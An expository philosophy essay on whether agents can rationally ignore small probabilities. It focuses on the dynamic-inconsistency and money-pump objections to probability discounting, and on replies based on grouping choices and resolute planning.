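# The dynamic-inconsistency objection to discounting small probabilities

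## Why some theorists ignore small probabilities

In standard decision theory, an agent choosing under uncertainty should give every possible result some weight, however improbable it is. A minority of theorists hold that an agent may, or even should, ignore a possibility once it is improbable enough, whatever is at stake. This proposal, called discounting small probabilities, is some three centuries old and has had a revival since 2014. One objection to it concerns choices made over time. The force of that objection depends a good deal on which problems the advocates of discounting want to solve and which version of the rule is being considered.

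### Expected utility and long shots

A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability: a ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, say, or (the limiting case) a certain $20. An agent's utility function gives every outcome a number that measures how much the agent values it. To get the expected utility of a prospect, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

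EU(X) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, the rationality of choosing means to one's ends.

In 1713, Nicolaus Bernoulli raised a problem for maximising expected money. In his St Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives $2ⁿ if that takes n flips. Heads on the first flip has probability 1/2 and pays $2, heads on the second has probability 1/4 and pays $4, and so on. Each possible length of the game therefore adds $1 to the expected payoff, which is infinite. An agent who maximises expected money would pay any finite price to play, although the chance of winning more than $1,000 is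 below one in 500. Bernoulli thought that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins.

His cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered that each extra dollar matters less to a player who already has many, which makes the expected utility of the game finite. This works for money, but Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the expected utility is infinite again if the prize is something whose value does not diminish as the player gets more of it, possibly days of life. The paradox comes from unbounded utility, meaning that for any outcome, however good, there is another that is as many times better as one likes.

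Infinite sums are not essential either. In Pascal's mugging, a 2009 story by Nick Bostrom, a stranger offers to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. In Russell's (2022) *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal puts the chance that the man will deliver at one in ten quadrillion and values the wallet at one unit of utility, the same as a happy day. The promise is then worth 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 units in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Some philosophers reply that his confidence should shrink faster than the promise grows. Perhaps it should, but expected utility theory by itself does not require this, and if his confidence shrinks more slowly than the promise grows, the mugger can still get the wallet by raising the offer enough.

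The possible mistake here is called fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call it recklessness and define it exactly. For any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, there is a finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for sure. This follows from the formula above if utility is unbounded. If getting nothing has zero utility, we can choose a y whose utility exceeds u(x)/p, so that p × u(y) is greater than u(x).

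Most people find that conclusion very hard to accept, but not everyone thinks this reaction should settle the matter. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, grants that the intuition against fanaticism is very appealing but argues that nobody can satisfy it in full generality.

### The proposal and its thresholds

Nicolaus Bernoulli had his own cure for the game he had invented. In a letter of 1714 he wrote that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". D'Alembert, Buffon and Condorcet took up the idea in the same century and Borel in the twentieth, and a list of endorsements that Barrington compiled has some twenty entries. (The list may be a little generous. It includes Lara Buchak, who by Beckstead and Thomas's account floated a version of the idea without endorsing it.)

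Two recent defences of ignoring small probabilities have shaped the present debate. One, Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), starts from the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game in which the payoffs alternate between gains and losses. If a coin first lands heads on flip n, the player receives (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ/n dollars. Multiplying the payoffs by their probabilities gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. Rearranging the terms can produce any total, so the game has no expected value. If the agent ignores the long runs of tails, only finitely many terms remain, and their sum is the same in any order. Smith concludes that discounting is rationally permissible, without claiming that it is required, and allows the threshold to vary between situations.

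Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, goes further and holds that agents ought to discount small probabilities. He objects that in some situations, people who maximise expected utility will, with high probability, needlessly end up poor and close to death. An old argument for maximising expected utility is that over a long series of ordinary gambles, average gains almost certainly come close to expected utility, so maximising it is almost certainly the best policy. The same kind of reasoning counts against maximising in a series of muggings, where, as Kosonen observes, the policy almost certain to do best is to refuse every time.

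Theorists who ignore small probabilities disagree about how small a probability must be. Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 dies within the day, a possibility that reasonable people of that age disregard. Condorcet put it at 1 in 144,768. He subtracted the chance that a man of 37 dies within 24 hours from the chance that a man of 47 does, because nobody worries about the difference. Monton's threshold is far lower, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats a run of 50 tails from a fair coin as negligible.

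The choice of threshold changes the value of the St Petersburg game. If one ignores every outcome less probable than the threshold, the game is worth about $13 on Buffon's figure, $17 on Condorcet's and $50 on Monton's, because each remaining outcome adds a dollar to the expected value.

None of the three figures looks like a discovery about rationality, and Monton does not claim otherwise. He thinks the threshold is subjective within reason, so no single value binds everyone. Kosonen finds this acceptable for a person's own preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which prospects are better, not which ones someone prefers. A worry that Beckstead and Thomas raise seems harder to answer. Suppose an agent ignores all probabilities below 1 in 2 quadrillion. With unbounded utility, that agent will still give up any sure good for a large enough prize at a probability of exactly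 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is hardly less fanatical than doing so at slightly longer odds. A vague threshold makes the cutoff somewhat less sharp but does not remove the problem, and a much higher threshold would lead people to ignore risks they sensibly insure against.

### What is wrong with the simple rule

The most direct way to ignore small probabilities is naive discounting. The agent ignores each outcome whose own probability is below the threshold t, scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion so that they add up to one, and then maximises expected utility. It therefore acts as if it were certain that one of the remaining outcomes would occur.

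One problem for this rule is how to decide what counts as one outcome. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a whole number of dollars drawn at random from a long range starting at −1. If the range ends at 998, each of the 1,000 possible results has a probability of 0.001. The game is clearly worth playing, but if t is 0.005, every result falls below it and the rule leaves nothing to evaluate. Ordinary prospects have the same problem if they are described finely enough. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten happy years. Described that way, it is one outcome with probability 1/2, but ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely improbable.

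A natural response is to count two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. The different ways ten happy years could go then count as one outcome, as long as the agent is indifferent between them. This does not help with Pruss's game, in which every result pays a different sum. Kosonen considers letting the agent lower the threshold until at least one outcome is no longer ignored, but this too fails when the possible payoffs form a continuum and each has probability zero.

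The other difficulty concerns dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out at least as well whatever happens and might turn out better. Compare a free ticket that pays $1,000,000 with some probability below t and otherwise nothing with no ticket at all. Naive discounting deletes the million and ranks the two as equally good. One can patch this by bringing the ignored outcomes back to break ties, and then the ticket wins. The patch does not go deep enough, however, as an example of Kosonen's shows. Let t be 0.03 (absurdly high, to keep the arithmetic readable), let utility equal dollars, and take two prospects:

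- A pays $100 with probability 0.01, $10 with probability 0.50, and otherwise nothing.
- B pays $100 with probability 0.02, $10 with probability 0.49, and otherwise nothing.

Suppose further that the same random draw settles both prospects, and that they differ only in one event of probability 0.01, where A pays $10 and B pays $100. B dominates A. But under naive discounting A is worth 0.50/0.99 × 10, or about 5.05, and B only 0.49/0.98 × 10 = 5. A ranks strictly higher, so a tie-breaking rule cannot restore dominance. Raising the prize from $10 to $100 makes the prospect worse because the agent counts the 0.01 as part of the total probability of winning $10, but ignores it as a separate chance of winning $100.

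Ignoring improbable states of the world, instead of improbable outcomes, gives the right answer in this case but can produce cyclic preferences in others. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and t is 0.02. Prospect X pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and otherwise nothing, Y pays $10 on every number, and Z pays $1,000 on 1 and otherwise $1. An agent compares the prospects in pairs, treating numbers as one state when the difference between them affects neither payoff. The agent prefers X to Y, because a 0.02 chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count, and Y to Z, because a 0.01 chance is not. But when the agent compares Z with X, 1 and 2 are separate states, each too improbable to count, so the agent prefers Z, which pays $1 more than X on all the other numbers.

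### Ignoring extremes instead of outcomes

The more defensible rules look at where an outcome stands in the whole range of a prospect and not at its own probability. Stochastic discounting does this by levels. The agent lists the possible gains from smallest to largest and, for each step up, multiplies the extra utility by the probability of doing at least that well. The agent stops when that probability drops below t:

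P(at least x₁) × u(x₁) + P(at least x₂) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + …

Losses work the same way in the other direction, and full expected utility breaks ties. In effect, any gain beyond the last level that counts is treated as a gain of that level, so an improbable jackpot still counts, but only as a gain of that size.

Tail discounting ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a slice of probability of size t at each end, except to break ties. What remains is the middle of the distribution, whose expected utility the agent calculates after scaling its probabilities up to one. Beckstead and Thomas formulated this rule as a cleaned-up version of what Smith and Monton defend, though they do not themselves accept it. It copes easily with Pruss's game: after the agent cuts five results from each end, the rest still average $498.50, the same as before. (Pruss's own remedy also trims both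 ends, but it replaces the extreme values with the cut-off values instead of dropping them.)

For prospects A and B, with t still at 0.03, the rules give these values:

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Better prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, nothing ignored | 6.00 | 6.90 | B |
| Naive discounting | 5.05 | 5.00 | A |
| Stochastic discounting | 5.10 | 5.10 | B, on the tie-break |
| Tail discounting | 5.11 | 5.11 | B, on the tie-break |

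In the stochastic row, both prospects give a 0.51 probability of at least $10, and the chance of $100 is too small to count, so each is worth 0.51 × 10. Under tail discounting, the agent removes 0.03 of probability from the worst outcomes, which leaves 0.46 for nothing. The agent also removes 0.03 from the best outcomes, which eliminates the whole chance of $100 and part of the chance of $10. This leaves 0.48 for $10 in both cases, so each prospect is worth 0.48/0.94 × 10.

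Under tail discounting, an agent may still pay the mugger if they already have a more than negligible chance of something as good as the prize, as a believer who hopes for heaven might, because the prize then does not count as an extreme outcome. Stochastic discounting avoids this if the agent counts gains and losses from the status quo instead of final levels of utility. Cibinel (2023) argues more generally, in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, that any procedure for separating the small probabilities that matter from those that do not will either produce fanatical verdicts of its own or lead to circular preferences. Tail discounting values each prospect independently of the alternatives, so it cannot produce circular preferences, and the believer's willingness to pay seems to be the fanatical verdict it produces instead. Still, tail discounting respects dominance and does not depend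 on how finely anyone describes the outcomes, so an objection that applied only to naive discounting would have little force.

### Plans

The choices discussed so far were not part of a series. Decision theorists represent a series of choices as a tree with two kinds of branching point, choice nodes and chance nodes. The agent picks the branch at a choice node, while chance determines it at a chance node, where each branch has a known probability. A plan specifies what to do at every choice node that the agent might reach while following it.

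Suppose someone rolls a die and, on a six, may either take $10 or toss a coin for $30. The roll is a chance node, and the decision after a six is a choice node. Before the roll, each of the two plans is a prospect, whose probabilities come from multiplying along the branches. Taking the money gives a 1/6 chance of $10, and tossing the coin gives a 1/12 chance of $30. After a six, those chances are 1 and 1/2.

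*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) develops the dynamic-inconsistency objection. An agent who discounts small probabilities can adopt a plan while an outcome's probability is below the threshold, then prefer to depart from it once that probability rises above the threshold, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. An agent who foresees this may even pay to stop their later self from choosing freely.

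## How new information reverses a plan, and what that costs

### A reversal at the threshold

Let the threshold t be 0.001, and let utility equal pounds. A machine draws a number from 1 to 100. If it draws 100, which has probability p = 0.01, the agent may choose one of two things:

- A is a ticket that pays £1 million with probability q = 0.05 and otherwise nothing.
- B is £100 for sure.

On any other number the agent gets nothing and has nothing to decide.

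Before the draw, the plan to take B gives a 0.01 chance of £100. That chance is above the threshold, so the plan is worth 0.01 × £100 = £1. The plan to take A pays off only if the machine draws 100 and the ticket then wins, which has probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The agent ignores a chance this small, so it values the plan to take A at £0 and prefers the plan to take B.

If the machine draws 100, the ticket's chance of winning becomes 0.05, fifty times the threshold. A is then worth £50,000 and B only £100, so the agent takes A.

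Someone who maximises expected value prefers A both before and after the draw. Before the draw, the plan to take A is worth £500 and the plan to take B is worth £1. After it, A is worth £50,000 and B is worth £100. The draw multiplies both values by 100, so A is still worth 500 times as much as B.

The discounter knew from the start that it would have a choice only if the machine drew 100, and it knew what the odds would be then, so surprise can't explain its change of mind. No result of the draw could make it prefer the plan to take B. If the number is 100, it prefers A, and if the number is anything else, the two plans have the same payoff.

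The reversal also occurs under less crude versions of the rule. Naive and stochastic discounting both give the figures above. Tail discounting values the plan to take B at about 90p instead of £1, and A after the draw at about £49,100 instead of £50,000, but the ranking of A and B still reverses.

The general condition is simple. Write a for the utility of A's prize and b for the utility of B. The preference reverses whenever

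p ≥ t, q ≥ t, pq < t and q × a > b > 0.

Each stage is probable enough to count on its own, but the two together are not, and the prize is big enough to make A attractive once the agent reaches the choice. (Tail discounting needs p and q to be strictly above t, and a slightly bigger prize.) Such cases always exist, because for any q with t ≤ q < 1, t/q is larger than t, so p can take any value with t ≤ p < t/q.

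In the example, the agent's plan conflicts with its later choice if p, the probability of reaching the choice, is at least 0.001 but less than 0.02. Outside this range the two agree. If p is 0.02 or more, the agent counts the chance of the million from the beginning, so it plans to take A. If p is below 0.001, the agent ignores both plans' chances of winning, and the tie-break by full expected utility favours A. So as p rises from zero, the agent's plan changes from A to B and back to A, which is hard to explain by anything about A and B themselves.

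### The axiom behind it

Independence is the axiom of expected utility theory that the discounter violates here. It requires that if X is better than Y, then X mixed with Z is better than Y mixed with Z in the same proportion. Expected utility satisfies it because a mixture that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise has the value

p × EU(X) + (1 − p) × EU(Z).

Replacing X with Y changes only the first term, which is always larger with the better of the two. In the example, Z is getting nothing. The agent prefers A to B, but prefers a 0.01 chance of B to a 0.01 chance of A, because the probability of winning A's prize then falls below the threshold while the probability of winning B's stays above it.

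Violating Independence is not a decisive objection on its own, because many people do it and some theorists defend them. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, describes a person who would take a sure $100,000 over a coin toss for $300,000, but would take a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 over a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. Cutting both chances of winning by the same proportion reverses the preference, a pattern economists call the common-ratio effect.

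The discounter's reversal has the same form as the common-ratio effect but goes in the opposite direction. In the common-ratio effect, the riskier prospect becomes more appealing as both chances shrink, until the size of the prize is nearly all that matters. The discounter switches from the riskier prospect to the safer one. Sympathy for ordinary violations of Independence therefore does not automatically extend to this one, and advocates of discounting cannot defend it simply by pointing out that everybody violates Independence.

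### Moving or softening the threshold

Lowering the threshold below 0.001 changes which cases cause trouble, but there are always some. With Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, p and q could each be 1 in 100 million. Each is far above the threshold, but their product, 1 in 10 quadrillion, is below it. The sums in the example would have to be much larger for anyone to care about such small chances, but if utility is unbounded, some outcomes are good enough.

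Making the threshold vague does not help much either. The example works for every threshold above 0.0005 and up to 0.01 (just short of 0.01 for tail discounting), so an agent unsure where in that range its threshold lies will still reverse its preference.

A more promising change is to remove the sudden drop. Monton discusses reducing the weight of probabilities just above the threshold, so that a chance fades out gradually instead of vanishing at a line. To see whether this could work, suppose that the agent gives a chance p of a prize the weight w(p), where impossibility has weight 0 and certainty has weight 1, and values a prospect with a single prize at the weight times the utility of the prize. Prelec notes that several theories of risky choice value such prospects in this way. Then:

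- before the draw, the plan to take A is better if w(pq) × a > w(p) × b;
- after the draw, A is better if w(q) × a > b.

Dividing the first line by w(p), when that is positive, makes the two easy to compare. They agree for all possible prizes only if

w(pq) = w(p) × w(q).

If w(pq)/w(p) differs from w(q), we can choose prizes a and b so that b/a lies between those two values. The agent will then prefer one option before the draw and the other after it. Ordinary expected utility avoids this reversal because w(p) = p, so both values equal q.

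No rule that gives zero weight to probabilities below a threshold t can satisfy w(pq) = w(p)w(q) for all p and q. If t is 0.001, for example, then 0.05³ = 0.000125 is below the threshold and has zero weight. But the equation would make its weight w(0.05)³, which is positive if a 0.05 chance has any weight. The same thing happens with any q between t and 1 that has positive weight, because multiplying q by itself enough times takes it below t, while a product of positive weights is never zero. The equation therefore fails somewhere whether w rises smoothly from zero above the threshold or jumps.

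Some weightings other than the ordinary one satisfy the equation. Diecidue, Schmidt and Zank (2006), in *Parametric Weighting Functions*, study rank-dependent theories, which weight the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one. (Stochastic discounting of gains has this form, with weight p from the threshold up and zero below it, although their theorems assume a weight that rises continuously.) They show that if mixing two prospects with the worst outcome never changes the preference between them, the weight must be a power of the probability, such as p². An agent with that weighting would treat a chance of 0.0005 as if it were 0.00000025. This discounting is severe, but the weight is not zero, so with unbounded utility a large enough prize makes up for it and fanaticism returns. Diecidue and colleagues also find that if mixing with the best outcome must not change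 preferences either, only expected utility remains.

The reversal seems to come from the feature that attracted people to discounting. An agent that gives zero weight to every small enough chance, and positive weight to some larger chance short of certainty, will sometimes reverse its plans.

### Paying to remove an option

Kosonen argues that the agent will not only change its mind but also pay to do so. Her argument uses a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. The structure comes from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) and works with the numbers above.

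The agent starts with a 0.01 chance of £100. It knows that if the machine draws 100, someone will offer to swap the £100 for the ticket with a 0.05 chance of £1 million. Before the draw, it can pay 50p to have that later offer withdrawn. Three plans are open to it:

| Plan | If the number is 100 | On any other number | Value to the discounter before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to pay, later keep the £100 | £100 | Nothing | £1 |
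| Pay 50p | £99.50 | Loss of 50p | 50p |
| Refuse to pay, later swap | 0.05 chance of £1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

An agent with foresight uses backward induction, which means predicting its later choices first and then choosing now based on them. It predicts that it would accept the swap, because it would then value the ticket at £50,000, so it does not expect to carry out the first plan in the table. Refusing to pay would leave it with the third plan, which it values at nothing. It values paying at 50p, so it pays.

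Yet it could have had the same 0.01 chance of £100 without paying, by turning down both offers. That would have left it 50p better off whatever number the machine drew. The fee could be anything up to £1 (or about 90p under tail discounting), and scaling up all the prizes increases it in proportion.

The agent may even regret its purchase. If the machine draws 100, the agent has £99.50, and by its own rule it would give up all of that and much more for the ticket it paid to make unavailable.

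The argument here uses backward induction without requiring the agent to trust its own rationality after acting irrationally, so it largely avoids one reason some philosophers distrust the method. Suppose that refusing to pay were rational. The agent could then reach the later choice without having made a mistake, and would choose rationally there, which for this agent means swapping. But then refusing is worth nothing to it and paying is worth 50p, so refusing was not rational after all.

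Elga and Gustafsson (2026) generalize this reasoning in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. They mainly discuss people who dislike betting on events with unknown odds, but part of their proof applies to any agent that foresees a certain kind of reversal. Such an agent prefers X to Y now, but expects to find Y at least as good as X whether it learns that some event has happened or that it has not. The discounter fits this description when X is the plan to take B, Y is the plan to take A, and the event is the draw.

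In Elga and Gustafsson's pump, the agent pays to avoid learning the result before it chooses. The discounter would also pay to stay ignorant, even when the information is free, because it would keep B if it had to decide about the swap without knowing the number. The proof requires the original preference to be strong enough to survive a small fee. A preference that rested only on a tie-break would not survive one, but here the discounter prefers the plan to take B by £1.

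The Continuity money pump is named after the axiom that a small enough change in probabilities should not overturn a strict preference. Under naive or stochastic discounting, an agent with a 0.000999 chance of £1 million values that chance at nothing but would pay almost £1,000 to raise it to 0.001. Kosonen thinks this is less serious than the Independence money pump, because the agent at least gets an extra one-in-a-million chance of the prize for its money.

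### Choosing without foresight

The agent pays the 50p because it looks ahead. A myopic agent instead assesses each offer as if it were the only choice it would ever make. A myopic discounter turns down the first offer, since a 0.01 chance of £100 is worth £1 to it without the fee and only 50p after the fee. If the machine draws 100, the discounter accepts the swap. It has lost no money to anyone, but it has carried out the plan it ranked last.

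Kosonen shows that this agent loses money in a reversed version of the pump. It now starts with the ticket, which gives it a 0.05 chance of £1 million if the machine draws 100 and nothing otherwise. Before the draw, someone offers to swap the ticket for a 0.01 chance of £100, for a fee of 50p. At this point the ticket has a 0.0005 chance of winning, which the agent ignores, so it accepts. If the machine draws 100, the same person offers to exchange the £100 for the ticket, and the agent accepts again. Whatever number the machine draws, the agent ends up 50p poorer than if it had kept the ticket. An agent with foresight would have foreseen the second exchange and refused the first, so each kind of agent loses money in one of the two pumps.

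Planning without asking whether one will follow the plan does not help either. Such an agent would make the first exchange intending to keep the £100, but would then give it up when the time came.

Kosonen's "Discounter's Ruin" case shows how far a myopic discounter can depart from its own view of small probabilities. The agent can first accept a 0.01 chance of $10, with a loss of 1 cent otherwise. If it wins, it can exchange the $10 for a 0.01 chance of $10,000, with a loss of $10 otherwise. If it wins again, it can exchange the $10,000 for a 0.01 chance of $10 million, with a loss of $10,000 otherwise. The offers can continue like this indefinitely.

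Kosonen sets the threshold just below 0.01, but the argument also works at 0.001. Each gamble's chance of winning is large enough to count. The first gamble is worth about 9 cents, the second about $90, compared with the $10 in hand, and the third about $90,000, compared with $10,000. The agent therefore accepts each offer when it comes. But the chance of winning all three is one in a million, far below the threshold. If someone had offered the three gambles as a single package at the outset, the agent would have ignored the $10 million, valued the package at roughly ten cents less than nothing, and refused it. With eight gambles, the chance of winning them all falls below even Monton's threshold.

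This looks like a deeper problem than the lost 50p, because a myopic discounter pursues the kind of remote chance it means to ignore, as long as that chance is divided into stages.

An agent with foresight would take the first of the three gambles but decline the second, because it would know that winning $10,000 would tempt it into the third. It would want the second gamble if the third did not follow. Under naive or stochastic discounting, it would therefore pay up to about $80 to have the third offer withdrawn, although it could decline that offer for free. This is the same money pump as the one for Independence, except that the agent would pay more.

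### What the loss is supposed to show

A money-pump argument, as Gustafsson defines it, needs only a possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent pays for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face. So a discounter can't answer the argument by saying that it has never met anyone who makes such offers, though that is probably true. The agent must know its choices in advance because it isn't irrational to lose money to someone who knows more than you do. In the pump above, the agent knows everything that the person taking its 50p knows.

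Paying the 50p is sensible given the agent's preferences, and so is accepting the swap if that choice arises. In the argument, the loss is therefore evidence that the preferences themselves are at fault.

A defender of discounting may answer that the agent has not paid for something it could have had for nothing, because the free plan was never available. Before the draw, the agent cannot make its later self keep the £100. It can either pay 50p for a 0.01 chance of £100 or end up with a chance of £1 million that it regards as negligible, and it picks the better option.

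Gustafsson considers this reply for a different money pump and grants that the first choice does seem rational. But keeping the £100 requires neither luck nor anyone's permission. The free plan is out of reach only because the agent will prefer not to follow it, and the argument calls those preferences into question. Kosonen answers the reply in the same way.

I​t helps to compare someone who pays to have the drinks cabinet locked because they expect a craving.

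That person can disown the later desire as a lapse, but the discounter cannot, because the same rule, with the same threshold and utilities, produces both its plan and its departure from the plan.

Whether being exploitable makes a discounter irrational is still open to dispute. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that anyone who argues that it does must answer objections and show that suitable alternative preferences escape such money pumps. A discounter might also accept that their earlier and later preferences conflict but deny that they have to act on the later one. They could resolve to keep the £100 and then do so.

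## Replies that group choices or commit to a plan

A discounter that admits its earlier and later preferences conflict may still hope to avoid the damage this conflict causes. It could evaluate a series of choices together instead of one at a time, or adopt a plan and carry it out whatever it later prefers.

### Judging similar choices together

Grouping began as a reply to a slightly different objection. In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected*, Isaacs (2016) argued that anyone who ignores small enough probabilities will accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little reward. Kosonen describes this as a problem about choices made over time, and repetition alone is enough to produce it.

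Suppose the threshold t is 0.001, and an act brings $1 but carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a disaster as bad as losing $1 million. An agent who maximises expected utility refuses, because the expected loss from the risk is $100. A discounter ignores the risk and accepts every time the opportunity arises. Over 7,000 such acts, disaster is more likely than not, and the discounter gains at most $7,000 from them.

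Kosonen reports that Smith (2016), in *Infinite Decisions and Rationally Negligible Probabilities*, and Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, both answered that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This seems at least partly right, because the 7,000 acts together carry a risk of about one half, which no discounter would ignore.

The problem arises near the threshold. Ten acts carry a total risk of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰, or about 0.0009996, which the agent ignores. Eleven carry about 0.0011, which it counts. The agent therefore values a plan of ten acts at about $10 but considers a plan of eleven worse than losing $1,000, so it plans to stop after ten. Once it has survived ten, however, the eleventh carries a risk of only 1 in 10,000, and even ten more would stay below the threshold, so it continues. It changes its mind as early as the first act, after which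 it already finds ten more acceptable, making eleven in all. The agent abandons its plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened, so the solution to Isaacs's problem has produced a new case of dynamic inconsistency.

Foresight helps when the agent knows how many opportunities it will have, say 100. It can predict that it will take the last ten, since by then the remaining risk is below the threshold whatever it does. If it acted at any earlier opportunity, it would take at least eleven risks from then on, which would exceed the threshold, so it declines. It ends up taking ten risks, as planned, but has to put off all the benefits until the end. An agent that does not know when the opportunities will stop cannot use this strategy, because it cannot tell which ten will be the last.

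The other remedy is to count the risks already survived. The agent then stops after ten acts because continuing would push the total risk of the series above the threshold of 0.001. This works, but it makes the right choice depend on dangers that can no longer hurt anyone. After ten acts, a further risk of 1 in 2 million is enough to exceed the threshold. The agent would give up almost $1,000 to avoid that risk, while someone with the same future but no past risks would not give up a dollar to avoid a risk 1,000 times as large.

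Someone who groups choices also needs an account of which ones are relevantly similar. Cycling without a helmet and driving without a seatbelt are different activities, but both can kill, so a person who groups choices by result will have to put nearly everything dangerous into one group. The total risk is then far above any plausible threshold, which leaves little to ignore. If the groups are narrow, the risk in each can fall below the threshold and be ignored separately.

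A similar problem arises within a single choice. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two commanders who each want to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of going astray and killing civilians, where probabilities below 0.003 are ignored. Boris's stray missile would hit a building with 100 people. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people and the other with 101, each with probability 0.002. If the commanders compare each state with the threshold separately, Doris may fire but Boris may not. Stochastic discounting treats the two alike, but it has no corresponding way to add up risks across separate choices, and the phrase "relevantly similar" does not supply one.

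Even with a satisfactory account of similarity, a discounter might dislike what grouping implies, because it adds up small chances of gain as well as small chances of harm. Suppose that Pascal expects ten muggers, each independently making the original offer at the original odds. His chance of winning at least one prize is about 1 in a quadrillion, which is above Monton's threshold. The whole series is then worth about 1,000 happy days to him and costs the equivalent of ten, so he should pay all ten muggers, even though he would refuse any one of them alone.

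Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, also argues that when we think of each moral decision as part of a larger series, all but the most risk-averse of us would prefer to choose the highest expected value every time. Thoma, in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, raises a related objection to Lara Buchak's theory of rational risk aversion. If agents consider all the gambles they expect to face, the theory recommends roughly what expected utility theory does. If they may frame their choices more narrowly, its advice depends on how they happen to frame them, and it gives much less guidance. Thoma thinks this is a challenge for alternatives to expected utility theory in general, and the ten muggers case suggests that it applies to discounting too.

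Smith could answer the finite examples without grouping choices. As Kosonen reads him, an agent facing finitely many possible outcomes could set the threshold below every relevant probability. But the agent would then no longer ignore Pascal's mugger, whose offer is also finite. This reply therefore preserves Smith's treatment of infinite games but gives up much of what Monton wanted.

Kosonen says briefly that grouping choices does not stop the money pumps. The reason is fairly easy to see in the pump for gains, where the agent pays 50p to have a tempting later swap withdrawn. The two choices there are not repetitions of one small risk, and the agent already evaluates them together when it ranks the plans before the draw. The pump depends on whether the agent still follows that ranking once it knows the number.

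### Carrying out the plan

A resolute agent follows the plan it ranked first. It refuses to pay the 50p, and if the machine draws 100, it keeps the £100 and turns down the ticket, even though it would prefer the ticket if it faced that choice in isolation. Kosonen grants that a discounter might accept this result, since it isn't outrageous to prefer a certain £100 to a 0.05 chance of £1 million.

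One difficulty, however, is that a resolute agent's choice can depend on when it made its plan. In that example, the threshold t is 0.001 and the machine draws 100 with probability 0.01. Suppose the agent had instead planned a day earlier, on Monday, when there was only a 1 in 20 chance that anyone would switch the machine on. Its chance of reaching the choice was then 0.0005, which is below the threshold, so the two plans tied and the tie-break favoured the ticket. This agent takes the ticket, while one who planned on Tuesday keeps the £100, even though they have the same utilities and threshold and now face the same choice.

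Kosonen's main objection to resolute choice comes from a version of the money pump that includes losses. A machine draws a number from 1 to 100. If the number is 98 or lower, the agent gets $1. If it is 99 or 100, the agent can either take nothing or toss a coin, winning $1 on heads and losing $1 million on tails. Let t be 0.02 and let utility equal dollars. Before the draw, someone offers to remove the option of taking nothing if the agent pays half a cent.

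| Plan | On 1 to 98 | On 99 or 100 | Value under stochastic discounting before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to pay, later toss | $1 | $1 or a loss of $1 million, on a coin toss | $0.99 |
| Pay, and have to toss | $1 less the fee | The same coin toss, less the fee | About $0.985 |
| Refuse to pay, later take nothing | $1 | Nothing | $0.98 |

The plan to toss gives a 0.99 chance of $1 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1 million. The agent ignores the loss because its probability is below the threshold, so the toss looks like an extra 0.01 chance of a dollar. If the draw is 99 or 100, the chance of the loss rises to one half. The toss is then worth about minus $500,000 and the agent would much rather take nothing. An agent with foresight predicts this before the draw, and therefore pays half a cent to make sure that it will have to toss. (Tail discounting gives the same ranking of the two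 free plans if t is 0.01.)

A resolute agent keeps its half cent, but only by tossing the coin. It could walk away with nothing, but instead it accepts an even chance of losing $1 million for an even chance of winning $1. The size of the loss makes no difference, since the agent ignored it when it made the plan. The agent would also go ahead with a biased coin that gave it a 0.999 probability of losing $1 million and a 0.001 probability of winning $1. Calculated from the start, the chance of the loss would be 0.01998, still just below the threshold, and the chance of winning a dollar would be 0.98002 instead of 0.98.

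Defenders of resolute choice can reply that their policy is meant to allow choices that would be unreasonable on their own, since the best plan may include a step that nobody would take outside it. Kosonen answers that this step is unreasonable even for a resolute agent.

She adds that the discounter has the same problem even without resolute choice. If it could bind itself before the draw, at no cost and without knowing the number, it would lock in the toss. Kosonen mentions the obvious reply that calling it irrational to lock in the toss amounts to calling the original preference irrational, and so begs the question.

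This is a fair reply to the point about locking in. Before the draw, locking in the toss is equivalent to preferring the plan to toss, and someone willing to ignore a 0.01 chance of losing $1 million has already accepted the trade. Much of the absurdity comes from setting the threshold far too high.

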